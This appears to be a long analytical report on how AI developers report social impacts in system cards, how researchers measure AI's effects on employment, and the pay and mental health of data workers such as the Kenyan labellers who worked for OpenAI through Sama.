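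Reuel and colleagues date the decline in environmental reporting from the third quarter of 2023. In the yearly averages, the largest drop came earlier, between 2022 and 2023. The average then held steady until 2025, when it fell again. Few reports date from 2022, and the mix of developers changed afterwards, so part of the early drop may come from new developers that never reported on the environment.

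Following a single developer over time avoids that problem. Meta described its bias evaluations well for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for the latest release the audit covered. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

Developers publish some results months after releasing a model. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report and published fairness results about a year and a half later. Environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large came out between six and eighteen months after the models did. An auditor should date every score, because a 0 at launch may become a 2 after many customers have already chosen a model.

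### Hard to measure, or dropped

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people about the reasons for these gaps. Five worked at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation.

Some of the explanations concern the difficulty of measurement. A company evaluator in France described designing new frameworks as "incredibly time consuming". A university researcher said that no evaluations exist for bias because it depends so much on context. That overstates the problem, since the audit found 465 third-party results on bias. Another interviewee said sensitive content is easier to define once the evaluator has settled on a cultural background, but called the other categories nebulous. Environmental impact is hard to report because some computing providers won't disclose where their data centres are, and the same electricity use can cause very different emissions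 in different places.

Interviewees also attributed the gaps to company priorities. A model designer at a US company said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and that "it's something we downplay". The designer also said companies often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are legally required. An interviewee in Canada called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies report nothing about it to avoid looking bad. The university researcher said toxic output gets attention because companies already treat it as a risk to their reputation.

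The environmental figures are the best evidence that firms cut back on reporting something they could measure. Developers reported energy use and emissions in 2022 with poorer tools, so difficulty alone cannot explain why they reported less in 2025. Difficulty is a better explanation for the limited reporting on privacy, because testing whether a model has memorised personal data is technically demanding and researchers still disagree about how to do it.

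Reuel and colleagues place labour, like privacy, among the categories that lack reliable methods. This is less convincing for labour, because their own appendix lists three published standards for assessing data work, and a developer can ask its suppliers about pay and hours without a new kind of test. Google and Cohere each averaged only 0.67 for labour, but their scores show that a large developer can publish something on the subject. The interviews suggest a plainer reason for the limited reporting, as one company evaluator said there was little real discussion of labour even though it deserved more.

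The interviews have weaknesses as evidence. Reuel and colleagues found participants through professional contacts and showed them charts of the trends before asking them to explain those trends. Several interviewees described the motives of companies in general. The interviewees' accounts are plausible, and most reliable when they describe their own employers.

### Where the audit stops

The audit records whether a developer reported an evaluation and in how much detail, not how good the evaluation was. A developer could score 3 by fully describing a badly designed bias test. Reuel and colleagues look at reporting first because, they argue, nobody can assess a test's quality until the developer has disclosed how it worked. On their scale, one added sentence can raise a score from 0 to 1, and they warn that publicising gaps could encourage superficial compliance.

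The audit is also limited in scope. Reuel and colleagues covered only the base-system categories because developers control them and can often assess them without knowing how customers will use a model. The audit therefore excludes effects on people and society, including job loss. Its seven categories include only one of the four harms that standard evaluations tend to miss, data workers' conditions. A developer could score 3 in every category without publishing anything about jobs, skills or the effects of long use.

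Reuel and colleagues also left out reports from joint testing with outside evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, because those focus on subjects like biosecurity. The low averages therefore describe social impact reporting and don't measure a developer's safety testing as a whole. Some members of the team had worked on models or evaluations in the dataset, but the team applied the same procedure to every item.

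### Counting tests instead of reports

For an earlier review, published in 2023, Weidinger and colleagues collected every social and ethical safety evaluation known to them and their reviewers up to 10 October that year. They included only evaluations that someone had applied to a generative AI system, and sorted them by their three layers. Weidinger and Isaac reported that 85.6% of the evaluations measured capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact.

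Members of the same Google DeepMind group repeated the exercise with a systematic search in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). They covered more than 200 evaluations in English from January 2018 to 15 December 2023, and again found few that tested anything beyond the model itself. Evaluations were especially scarce for socioeconomic and environmental harms and for harms to human autonomy, but the ones that existed were more likely to study people or society, which suits those harms better.

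Rauh and colleagues attribute the focus on models partly to habit, since AI practitioners know and favour automated benchmarks. Access probably mattered too, because outsiders could send prompts to a commercial model through its public interface but could not inspect its training data or filters.

Both counts end in 2023, so 85.6% is not a current figure. They also count published methods, so a benchmark used on forty models appears once. The figures describe the tools available to evaluators at the end of 2023, but they are weak evidence of how often developers used them.

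*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, October 2025) covers a wider range of AI systems. It is separate from the benchmark review by Bean and colleagues, which has almost the same title. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues extracted 791 measures from 257 papers that claimed to assess ethical principles. About 90% of the measures concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust.

Rismani and colleagues distinguish hazards, which are conditions that could lead to harm, from the harms people experience as a result. A model that produces offensive text, for example, is a hazard. One measure in their collection, the HONEST score, is the proportion of a model's completions that contain offensive content. It measures the hazard but not the effect on people who read the text. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such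 as a model or dataset, to harm that users experienced.

They also classed 205 of the measures under harms to social systems. All of these concerned either the environment or people's access to information and understanding, and none dealt with socioeconomic harm. Their search covered computing publications, mostly up to August 2023, so this doesn't show what economists had measured. But it suggests that an AI team searching its own field's literature would have found no ready-made measure of job loss.

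Only 26.9% of the measures included an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. Without one, readers cannot tell whether a developer's published number is acceptable, however precise it is.

### Who ran the tests

System cards also differ in how much they rely on outside evaluators. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran and funded them. Developers ran 68% internally, which leaves about 166 outside evaluations, an average of roughly two per card.

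Developers often use the same outside evaluators, and some of these evaluators receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders provides much of the evaluators' other funding. Evaluators need funding, and these ties don't show that any result is wrong, but five cards that cite the same evaluator are not five independent opinions. The mapping may also miss ties that evaluators and funders don't disclose.

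This qualifies the high third-party scores in Reuel and colleagues' audit. Most of those detailed third-party evaluations appear in papers and on leaderboards, so someone who reads only the system card will not see them.

### A procedure for a new system card

For each result, EvalEval, the research coalition behind the audit, checks whether an outsider could rerun the test, whether the record leaves out whole categories, who ran the test, and whether the score can be compared with others on the same benchmark. The steps below combine those checks with the scoring scale and the layers of evaluation.

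1. **List the harms before opening the card.** Start with the seven categories and add job loss, skill loss and long-term user effects. An auditor who starts from the developer's contents list will tend to adopt the developer's boundaries.
2. **Collect everything from the launch.** Include blog posts and technical reports, and note the date. Search the full text for each harm under several names, since a relevant passage may have no heading of its own.
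3. **Score each harm from 0 to 3.** Mark separately any place where the developer admits that it ran no test. Ask a second person to score a few of the harms independently.
4. **Write down what the developer examined.** It may have looked at the model's replies, people using the model, workers, or an effect on society. Note whether the result shows a hazard or a harm.
5. **Find out who ran the test and who paid.** *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes minimum conditions that third-party evaluators have proposed for independent work. They cover access to the model, payment that depends on the outcome, and when an evaluator should step aside.
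6. **Look for a threshold.** The card should explain what result would have delayed the release or changed the product.
7. **Follow up every 0 and 1.** Where outsiders can study the harm, search for their work. Where only the developer has the records, ask for them.

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a useful first test because it is long and detailed. Its two sentences on data workers score 1 because they state commitments without results. All nine Anthropic releases in Reuel and colleagues' audit scored 0 for labour, so these two sentences are an improvement. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra is a better test of step 4 for long-term user effects because it includes an emotional reliance score for teenagers.

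| Harm | Card | Detail | What the developer examined | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data workers' conditions | Fable 5.1 | 1 | Suppliers' commitments and contract terms | Pay, hours, number of workers, and checks that suppliers comply |
| Job loss | Fable 5.1 | 0, if a text search confirms it | No section on employment | Records of which work tasks people give the model |
| Skill loss | Fable 5.1 | 0, if a text search confirms it | No section on users' skills | Results for regular users working without the model |
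| Long-term user effects | GPT-6 Astra | At least 2 | The model's replies in difficult conversations | Follow-up data on the users themselves |

Under step 5, most of the Fable evaluations count as internal. Anthropic could answer the request about data workers without new research by publishing the wellness standards in its contracts and the rates its suppliers pay.

The Astra entry has the highest score in the table, a 2, but OpenAI measured a hazard (replies that might encourage reliance), not a harm. An auditor who recorded only the score would have counted long-term effects as covered.

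## Measuring effects on jobs

Anthropic's September 2026 system card has no section on employment, but even a thorough one could not have shown how many jobs the model will eliminate, because several steps separate a model's ability from a change in employment. The model has to be able to do a task, such as matching invoices to payments, and then produce finished work that a client would accept. Firms have to start using it and decide whether to sell more, charge less, hire fewer people or give their staff other work. Researchers use a different method to measure each step.

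| Step | Instrument | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do or speed up a task | Exposure scores | Whether it can finish a whole piece of work |
| A model delivers work that a client would accept | Benchmarks of paid work | Whether firms use it |
| People use the model at work | Usage records and surveys | Whether employers change their staffing |
| Employers hire or dismiss people | Payroll records, government registers, household surveys | Whether AI was the reason |

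### Exposure scores

An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. The set that most studies use comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and three colleagues. They began with O*NET, a US government database that divides each occupation into tasks. For every task, human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model would let a worker finish in half the time or less, with no loss of quality. They chose from three ratings:

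- **E1:** yes, with the model alone
- **E2:** yes, but only with extra software built on the model
- **E0:** no

Eloundou and colleagues calculated the share of each occupation's tasks that count as exposed in three ways. Alpha counts only E1 tasks, beta adds E2 tasks at half weight, and zeta adds them at full weight. Suppose a bookkeeper has ten equally important tasks, of which three rate E1, four E2 and three E0. The bookkeeper's exposure is 30% on alpha, 50% on beta and 70% on zeta.

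*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the most widely cited estimate, 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to AI, and 19% have at least half. *Configuration Work* (Alcaras and Ricci, 2025) quotes a much higher figure from the version of that study published in *Science* in 2024, in which 46% of jobs could have over half their tasks affected. The 46% figure includes the effects of software that developers were likely to build later.

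A model's high score does not indicate whether workers gain or lose. The same model could help one translator finish drafts in half the time and cause another to lose a client.

Lund and colleagues, at the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, argue that policy analysts use the 2023 scores for purposes they were never designed for. One problem is that the scores describe what GPT-4 could do in early 2023. Rating the tasks again with newer models does not solve this. When Yin and colleagues applied the same rubric with three more recent models, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models. If a score rises from one edition to the next, an evaluator therefore can't tell whether the cause is better AI or a different rater.

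O*NET describes American jobs, so researchers in other countries have to translate its categories into their own. It has no separate category for data workers, so studies that use it leave out people whose labour helped build the models.

Exposure scores treat a job as a list of separate tasks. Eloundou and colleagues said that their analysis could be invalid if this assumption proved wrong. Demirer and colleagues (2026) show why the order of tasks matters. Suppose a clerk reads an invoice, checks it against the order and files it. If a model can do the reading and the checking, the clerk hands work to the model once. If it can do the reading and the filing, the clerk has to do the checking in between, and the firm saves less, even though two of the three tasks are exposed in both cases.

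Some of these problems can be partly fixed. Frank and colleagues (2025) found that no single score predicted unemployment risk well, but a combination of five explained 29.8% of the variation between occupations. The scores are more reliable for ranking occupations than for predicting job losses. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) sorted US occupations by beta and then by five other measures of exposure, and found a similar employment pattern each time.

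### Benchmarks of paid work

Some benchmarks have models do the work instead of asking raters to estimate what they can do. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large US industries. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped to write them. The model must produce the documents, slides, diagrams or spreadsheets each task requires, and experts compare its work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

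GPT-4o scored 13.7% on OpenAI's benchmark, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range*. By the time OpenAI published the benchmark in September 2025, the best systems matched or beat professionals nearly half the time.

The later scores use a different scale. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* uses the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, gives models a web browser and a command line, and ranks them with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. In early June 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first, with 1,890. Elo ratings are relative, and a model 200 points ahead of another should win about 76% of their comparisons. The 1,890 can't be converted into a share of tasks on which Opus 4.8 matches a professional, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's original percentages.

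The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI models on whole projects from the freelance market. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page lists 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The projects took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 each. Human evaluators compare the model's files with those of the paid professional. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge the model's work at least as good.

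The best automation rate was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, dates these results to July 2026 but puts Fable 5 at 16.1%. Anthropic has since released newer models.

Part of the rise may come from a better test set-up rather than better models. For the July results, the testers gave each model up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent to criticise its drafts. The budget was $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5. These conditions are a fair test of what a firm could get from the models today.

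In autumn 2025, the best AI systems did about as well as professionals on half of GDPval's paid tasks but failed at more than 97% of a set of freelance projects. GDPval's tasks come with a clear brief and end with one delivery, while many of the freelance projects involve 3D models, sound or video and take days. Each figure depends mostly on which tasks were chosen, so neither is a reliable estimate of the share of work AI can do.

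Grading adds to the cost of these tests, and a cheaper method proved unreliable. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it on older models until it agreed with human evaluators overall. It ranked the newer models correctly but gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate human evaluators gave it. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its actual 3D model was malformed, and an evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice.

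### Why a benchmark score does not settle the matter

If a model passes every test of accounting and makes each accountant 50% more productive, the number of accounting jobs will depend on how much more accounting work customers buy as its price falls. Economists measure that response with the elasticity of demand, e. When the price falls by 1%, customers buy about e% more.

Let AI raise output per worker by a share g. If the price falls in proportion, it drops to 1/(1+g) of its old level, and customers buy (1+g)^e times as much. Each worker now produces (1+g) times as much, so the number of workers needed is:

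employment after ÷ employment before = (1+g)^e ÷ (1+g) = (1+g)^(e−1)

With g = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the result is 1.5^(−0.5), or about 0.82, so there are about 18% fewer jobs. With e = 1.5, the result is 1.5^0.5, or about 1.22, so there are about 22% more. At e = 1, employment does not change. The model and its benchmark score are the same in all three cases.

The formula assumes that AI helps every worker equally and replaces none of them outright. It also assumes that competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, and that their other costs fall in step with labour costs. Finally, it assumes that the elasticity stays constant over a large fall in price, and that customers' incomes, working hours and the quality of the product do not change.

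The result can reverse if firms don't pass on all of their cost savings to customers. In the example, full pass-through lowers the price by a third. If firms pass on only half of the savings, the price falls by a sixth. With e = 1.5, customers then buy 31% more instead of 84% more, and employment falls by about 12% instead of rising by 22%. An evaluator who wants to forecast job losses therefore needs evidence about competition in the industry as well as about demand.

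Someone can correctly predict a technology's progress and still be wrong about its effect on jobs, as happened in radiology. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet radiologists are in shorter supply than before. An ageing population needs more scans, and hospitals still need someone who can read them, check them against patients' histories, decide what is urgent and sign the reports.

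### Records of what people use AI for

The audit procedure for system cards suggested asking developers which work tasks their models are used for. Anthropic publishes some of this information in its Economic Index, separately from its system cards. The Index matches conversations with its model Claude to the tasks in O*NET and reports each task's share of conversations. It also sorts the conversations by type of use. Asking for a finished letter and sending it is closer to what Anthropic calls "automative" use, while working through several drafts with the model is closer to "augmentative" use.

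Alcaras and Ricci quote an early finding from the Index that about 36% of occupations use AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. The March 2025 release covered only Anthropic's consumer app. Releases from September 2025 onwards also include traffic from software that other companies built on Claude, so changes between earlier and later releases may partly reflect the wider coverage.

The Index records behaviour, so it is better evidence of use than an exposure score. But it covers only one company's products, and Claude itself classifies the conversations. A conversation about tax law could come from an accountant, a student or someone filling in their own return. The counts also leave out the work that AI creates. Alcaras and Ricci followed eight master's students for seven months, and the students found that prompting, checking and correcting the model interfered with their routines.

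In 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic introduced a measure that combines ratings of what language models could do with records of how people use Claude, giving more weight to automated use at work. This should make it a better guide to job displacement than either source alone, though it still depends on data from one developer's customers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026) reports that Anthropic found tentative evidence of slower hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI.

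Surveys can cover every AI product and include people who don't use any. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, teachers and software developers. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 41% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and trained staff, 93% had used one and 28% used one daily.

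Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other job tasks. Some tasks were new, such as checking AI output or, for teachers, detecting homework written by AI. AI can change a job in this way without changing the number of jobs.

### Young workers in the United States

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million Americans. They track the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with a sample of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. They divide occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compare employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

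Across all ages, the sample shows no widespread job loss. Employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. They are a useful comparison because a slump in demand for software, for example, should affect developers of every age.

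Firms adjusted by hiring fewer young people, like the invented firm that cancelled its plans for five trainees. Departures also fell, and for young workers they fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, so a count of layoffs would miss most of the effect. Base pay barely differed, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

Two other findings suggest that AI contributed to the fall in young people's employment. The fall was concentrated in occupations where the Economic Index shows that AI use is mostly automation, and it was steepest in the states that used Claude most relative to the size of their workforce. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive facts, not as estimates of what AI caused.

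#### Testing the rival explanations

Factors other than AI could explain slower employment growth among young workers in the occupations most exposed to it. Interest rates started rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, remote work may have made junior staff harder to train, and school closures may have left young graduates less prepared. To test some of these explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations that were alike in one respect but differed in exposure to AI. The table shows the gap in employment growth at ages 22 to 25 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for firms present in the data since 2018.

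| What the comparison holds constant | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Accounting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the gap. But the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how expensive borrowing affects a software company. Leaving out technology firms shrinks the gap only slightly, which is better evidence against interest rates as the explanation.

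Controlling for education halves the gap, and the estimate with all three controls is no longer statistically significant. This may be because something other than AI hurt young graduates, or because AI is best at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach. In the second case, controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. The payroll data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Earlier over-hiring accounts for some of the decline. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed. They have since lost about 30 points, 13 of which only reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 took them below their 2018–2019 position, and the decline continued for more than three years after the boom had unwound, longer than a simple correction should have lasted. However, Frank and colleagues (2026) found that exposed jobs were deteriorating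 before ChatGPT, so another cause may already have been contributing.

#### How far the result applies

ADP's clients are larger than the average firm. In the government's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was 2.2 points, compared with 13.2 in the ADP sample. The margin of error for the 2.2-point gap includes zero.

The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 21.3 points in the survey and 23.1 in the ADP data. They differ on education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The 19% figure is therefore better supported for office jobs in business than for the whole economy.

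The headline figures from different versions of the study are also not directly comparable. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a 16% decline in their November version after adjusting for changes at each firm, while the 19% figure has no such adjustment. On the current measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened by four points in the eleven months since. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the new version, they acknowledge that the firm-adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to technical choices. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks the main results as new payroll data come in.

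### Danish firms that did and did not adopt chatbots

An exposure score shows which workers could be affected by AI, but not whether their employer uses it. To fill that gap, Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to government registers of pay, hours and occupation. The late 2024 round covers about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They use a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes after November 2022 among workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots with changes over the same period among similar ones that did not.

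One study found no effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and its estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2%. This was true even for people who used chatbots every day. Chatbot users were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, often into better-paid work, but too few had moved to raise average earnings.

The Danish result for young workers bears most directly on the American study. Early-career employment in exposed occupations also declined in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. If adopting AI led firms to stop hiring juniors, it should have fallen more at the workplaces that encouraged chatbots.

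The design is valid only if adopters and non-adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths. Observable features of firms, such as size and age, explain only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within an occupation, which makes this assumption more believable. But the registers end in December 2024, before many firms had access to AI agents that could complete long tasks. The null result, though strong evidence about chatbots in their first two years, is therefore weak evidence about AI's effects on jobs in 2026.

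### Results from national data and from autumn 2026

In a series that began in 2025, Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale University measure how far the mix of occupations across the whole US labour market has shifted since ChatGPT's release, and compare this with the years when computers and the internet spread. Their index is the percentage of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the old mix. They found that the mix was changing only slightly faster than in those earlier periods, and that the change had started before ChatGPT's release. An index for all ages would barely change if employment fell only among the youngest workers, who make up less than 10% of the ADP sample.

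In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a monthly government survey to look for a rise in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026. They compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without a degree. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to either group. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence of a link between unemployment and remote work.

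Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts were ending too. Firms that reported intensive use of AI did not differ significantly from other firms in total employment.

Executives similarly reported almost no net effect on employment over three years in an international survey in which 78% of firms used AI, according to *THE DAILY SCRAPE* (Orrell, 2026). More than 40% of the firms expected AI to raise or lower their employment. US unemployment was 4.03% in November 2026, according to *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026). That rate rules out mass unemployment so far, but because it covers the whole economy, it is a poor measure of the effects on one age group in certain occupations.

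### How far the studies really disagree

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the researchers measured different things. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and instead takes a warehouse job or stays at university lowers employment in exposed occupations without adding to unemployment. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the fall in exposed ones, leaving total employment at ages 22 to 25 only about 2% lower. Fairlie and Wu's result is compatible with this pattern.

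The disagreement about firms is harder to explain. The American, Danish and French studies all find young people faring worse in occupations exposed to AI, but the Danish study does not find larger losses at workplaces that encourage AI use. One explanation is that something else is reducing junior hiring everywhere. Another is that AI also affects firms that haven't adopted it, and comparing them with adopters cannot detect a loss that both groups share. For example, a firm may lose orders to a rival that uses AI, or stop hiring trainees because it expects to need fewer of them.

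On present evidence, large overall job losses had not happened in the US by mid-2026. Fewer young people were getting into office jobs exposed to AI, and AI is a plausible cause of part of that decline, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. These studies count jobs, so they miss any skill loss among people who keep theirs.

### What data would separate AI from other causes

Interest rates, over-hiring and AI should leave different patterns across firms, even though all three arrived at about the same time.

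| Cause | Where junior hiring should fall most | When the fall should ease |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Firms that depend on borrowing or new investment | Some time after rates come down |
| Earlier over-hiring | Firms that expanded most in 2020–2022 | When staffing returns to its earlier trend |
| AI | Firms that automate junior tasks, after they start | Not while use keeps growing, unless demand grows too |

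To test these predictions, researchers need each firm's monthly hiring by age and occupation, its debt, its staffing before and during the pandemic, and the date it began using AI for particular tasks. They could then look at firms that had little debt and did not expand during the pandemic. If junior hiring at those firms fell only after they automated junior tasks, neither interest rates nor over-hiring would explain the drop well.

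No existing source has all the data needed to measure AI's effects on jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal would be frequent records for every worker in the economy, with age and occupation. They use payroll data from ADP, which removes the names of firms, so they can't match payrolls to records of AI adoption. Researchers can make that match with Danish registers, but the published results stop in 2024. AI developers could supply records of when each business customer started using their models and how much it uses them. Most firms buy from several developers, so researchers still couldn't use those records to attribute a change in hiring to one model.

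Even complete records would not establish whether AI caused a change in hiring, because firms choose when to adopt it. A company that expects a bad year may buy AI and freeze hiring for the same reason. To address this, a large employer could introduce an AI system at a randomly chosen half of its offices, and at the rest a year later. Interest rates and past hiring would affect both halves alike, so a lasting difference in junior hiring would be due to the system. The experiment would not capture jobs lost at competing firms, since measuring those requires market-wide data.

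## Measuring data workers' conditions and resource use

Studies of AI and employment rarely count data workers, so researchers have mostly had to study them one supplier at a time.

### What data workers do, and for whom

The simplest data work is annotation, such as drawing a box around a pedestrian in a photograph. Content moderators read or watch violent and sexual material and sort it into categories, either to remove it from a website or to train software that detects it. Raters compare a chatbot's answers. Professionals write tasks from their own field, an ideal answer to each, and a list of criteria for grading other answers. Software can check whether a program runs, but no comparable check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay people to define good work.

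Developers often buy this labour through intermediaries. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya. A firm called Crossing Hurdles advertised copywriting at $45 an hour and sent her to Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. An AI system interviewed her. The job required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Managers called the buyer "the client" and never told her whose model she was training.

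A worker in Katya's position cannot complain to the developer, and the developer may not know who recruited her. Fairwork, a research project at the University of Oxford that rates employers, reports that layered outsourcing leaves gaps in responsibility between clients, platforms, suppliers and subcontractors.

### The Kenyan labellers who worked for OpenAI

The best-documented case is still the one Perrigo (2023) reported in the TIME article *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm with staff in Nairobi. About three dozen workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Their labels trained a filter that OpenAI later built into ChatGPT.

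Perrigo read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers. OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time. Sama says the $12.50 rate also covered buildings, equipment and supervisors, so the difference was not all profit.

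Sama disputed several of the workers' statements.

| Question | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they were offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time |

A worker has just over two minutes for each passage at 250 passages a shift, and nearly eight minutes at 70. Time-stamped records from the labelling software would show which figure is right, and anonymous attendance figures would show how often people saw a counsellor. The pay figures are more reliable than the competing claims about counselling because payslips support them, while the counselling claims rest on four people's accounts and the company's denial.

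OpenAI said that it set no productivity targets and that Sama managed pay and mental health support. OpenAI had understood that Sama would limit exposure to explicit content and let workers refuse tasks without penalty. A developer's description of its contract terms is therefore weak evidence of what happens at the supplier. The same applies to the wellness standards that Anthropic mentions in its September 2026 system card.

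Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early. Most workers moved to lower-paid projects without their monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. Stopping harmful work can hurt the people doing it, so an auditor should also ask what a supplier offers them when a project ends.

### Evidence on moderators' mental health

Perrigo's four interviewees all described lasting mental harm, but four interviews cannot show how common it is. Ruth Spence and colleagues (2024) surveyed a larger group for *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being*. More than a quarter of the moderators had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw disturbing material more often reported more distress and secondary trauma, which is trauma from exposure to other people's suffering. The link was weaker among moderators with supportive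 colleagues. They surveyed the moderators only once, so they could not measure how anyone's health had changed since they started the job.

Court cases have produced medical evidence. In December 2024, lawyers for former Facebook moderators who had worked for Sama in Kenya filed reports in which a psychiatrist diagnosed more than 140 of the moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder. The diagnoses are serious evidence about those people, but they don't give a rate for moderators in general, because the people assessed were suing the companies and had volunteered for assessment.

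To estimate how much harm the work causes, researchers would need to assess moderators before they start, after some months, and again after they leave. They would compare the moderators with new staff at the same site who label harmless images. Suppliers could run such a study, since some already screen applicants' mental health. The data should go to independent researchers, because moderators have good reason to hide symptoms from an employer who decides whether to renew their contracts.

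In the Data Workers' Inquiry, which the sociologist Milagros Miceli and colleagues launched in 2024, data workers in countries including Kenya, Venezuela, Syria and Germany research their own workplaces with support from academics. They choose the questions, talk to colleagues and publish essays, films and podcasts. They know about problems that a standard wage survey might miss, such as unpaid time spent waiting for tasks. The method is good at finding problems and explaining how they arise, but it does not produce representative estimates of how many workers they affect.

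### High pay and insecure work

Some data workers now earn far more than Sama's labellers did. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026. But *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found that other data workers in the United States report low wages, unpaid waiting and training, and no mental health protection.

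An advertised hourly rate is a poor measure of income if the work can stop without notice. Two days after Katya started, Mercor paused her project, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. She had been saving for a deposit on a flat. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an induction 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep.

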